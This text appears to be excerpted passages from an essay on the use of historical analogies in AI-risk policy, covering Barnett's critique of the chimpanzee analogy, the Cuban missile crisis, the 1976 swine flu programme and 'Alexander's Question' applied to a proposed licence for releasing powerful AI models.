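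Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has objected to the analogies people use to argue that AI is dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, who also studies AI risk, once compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows how an AI could turn out badly despite a good upbringing, but says it doesn't show that this is likely. He would still use analogies to explain ideas, but would replace most arguments from analogy with detailed claims about AI itself. He thinks anyone who wants to predict from past cases should search for all the relevant ones, including those that go against their own view.

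His critics reply that detailed claims about future AI also depend on comparisons. Barnett expects companies to keep shaping AI to suit their customers, and calls this a simple extension of existing trends. One reader objected that this too assumes the future will resemble something familiar, and that leaving the assumption unstated makes it harder to criticise. Donato similarly argues that people facing a new problem can learn what works only from the past, so they will use historical analogies whether or not historians approve.

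That is a good argument for checking analogies, but it doesn't show that checking them improves decisions. Donato's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy's advisers examined several comparisons instead of accepting the first. They debated whether a surprise air strike on Cuba would be another Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped persuade Kennedy not to order one. But Neustadt and May picked that case because it went well, and Donato admits their methods guarantee nothing.

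Barnett's advice and the six steps lead to much the same conclusion. Once someone has written out the encryption argument, the premise that needs evidence is about which developers will publish which models, and further argument about the 1990s will not help establish it. It is also a mistake to reject every comparison because AI is different. AI does differ from encryption, but a critic still has to explain which difference breaks the determining relation.

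### What would change the answer

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu. American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and decided to vaccinate the whole country. Russell Alexander, a public-health doctor advising them, asked what evidence would persuade them to stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody gave him a proper answer. More than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn, but the pandemic never came, and officials ended the programme in December after some of them developed a paralysing illness.

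Neustadt and May named "Alexander's Question" after him, and recommended asking it before making a decision. For the licence, the answers might include these:

| What someone might learn | What it would do to the case for a licence |
| --- | --- |
| A developer outside the agency's reach has published an equally dangerous model | Remove most of it at that level of capability, but not above |
| China has stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models | Strengthen it, because a refused model would have fewer substitutes |
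| Novices with an unrestricted open model get much further towards a biological weapon than novices with existing tools | Strengthen it greatly, because the harm could be threshold harm |
| New safeguards survive determined attempts to remove them | Weaken the case for refusal, since the agency could require the safeguards instead |
| Defenders can fix software flaws about as fast as models find them | Weaken it for hacking, but not for biology |
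| Competent testers often disagree about which models are above the level | Weaken it, because decisions would be arbitrary |

Before passing a licensing law, Congress could check whether testers reach the same results by paying two laboratories to test the same ten models without seeing each other's results. If the laboratories disagreed about three of the ten, a developer's chance of getting a licence would depend heavily on which one tested its model.
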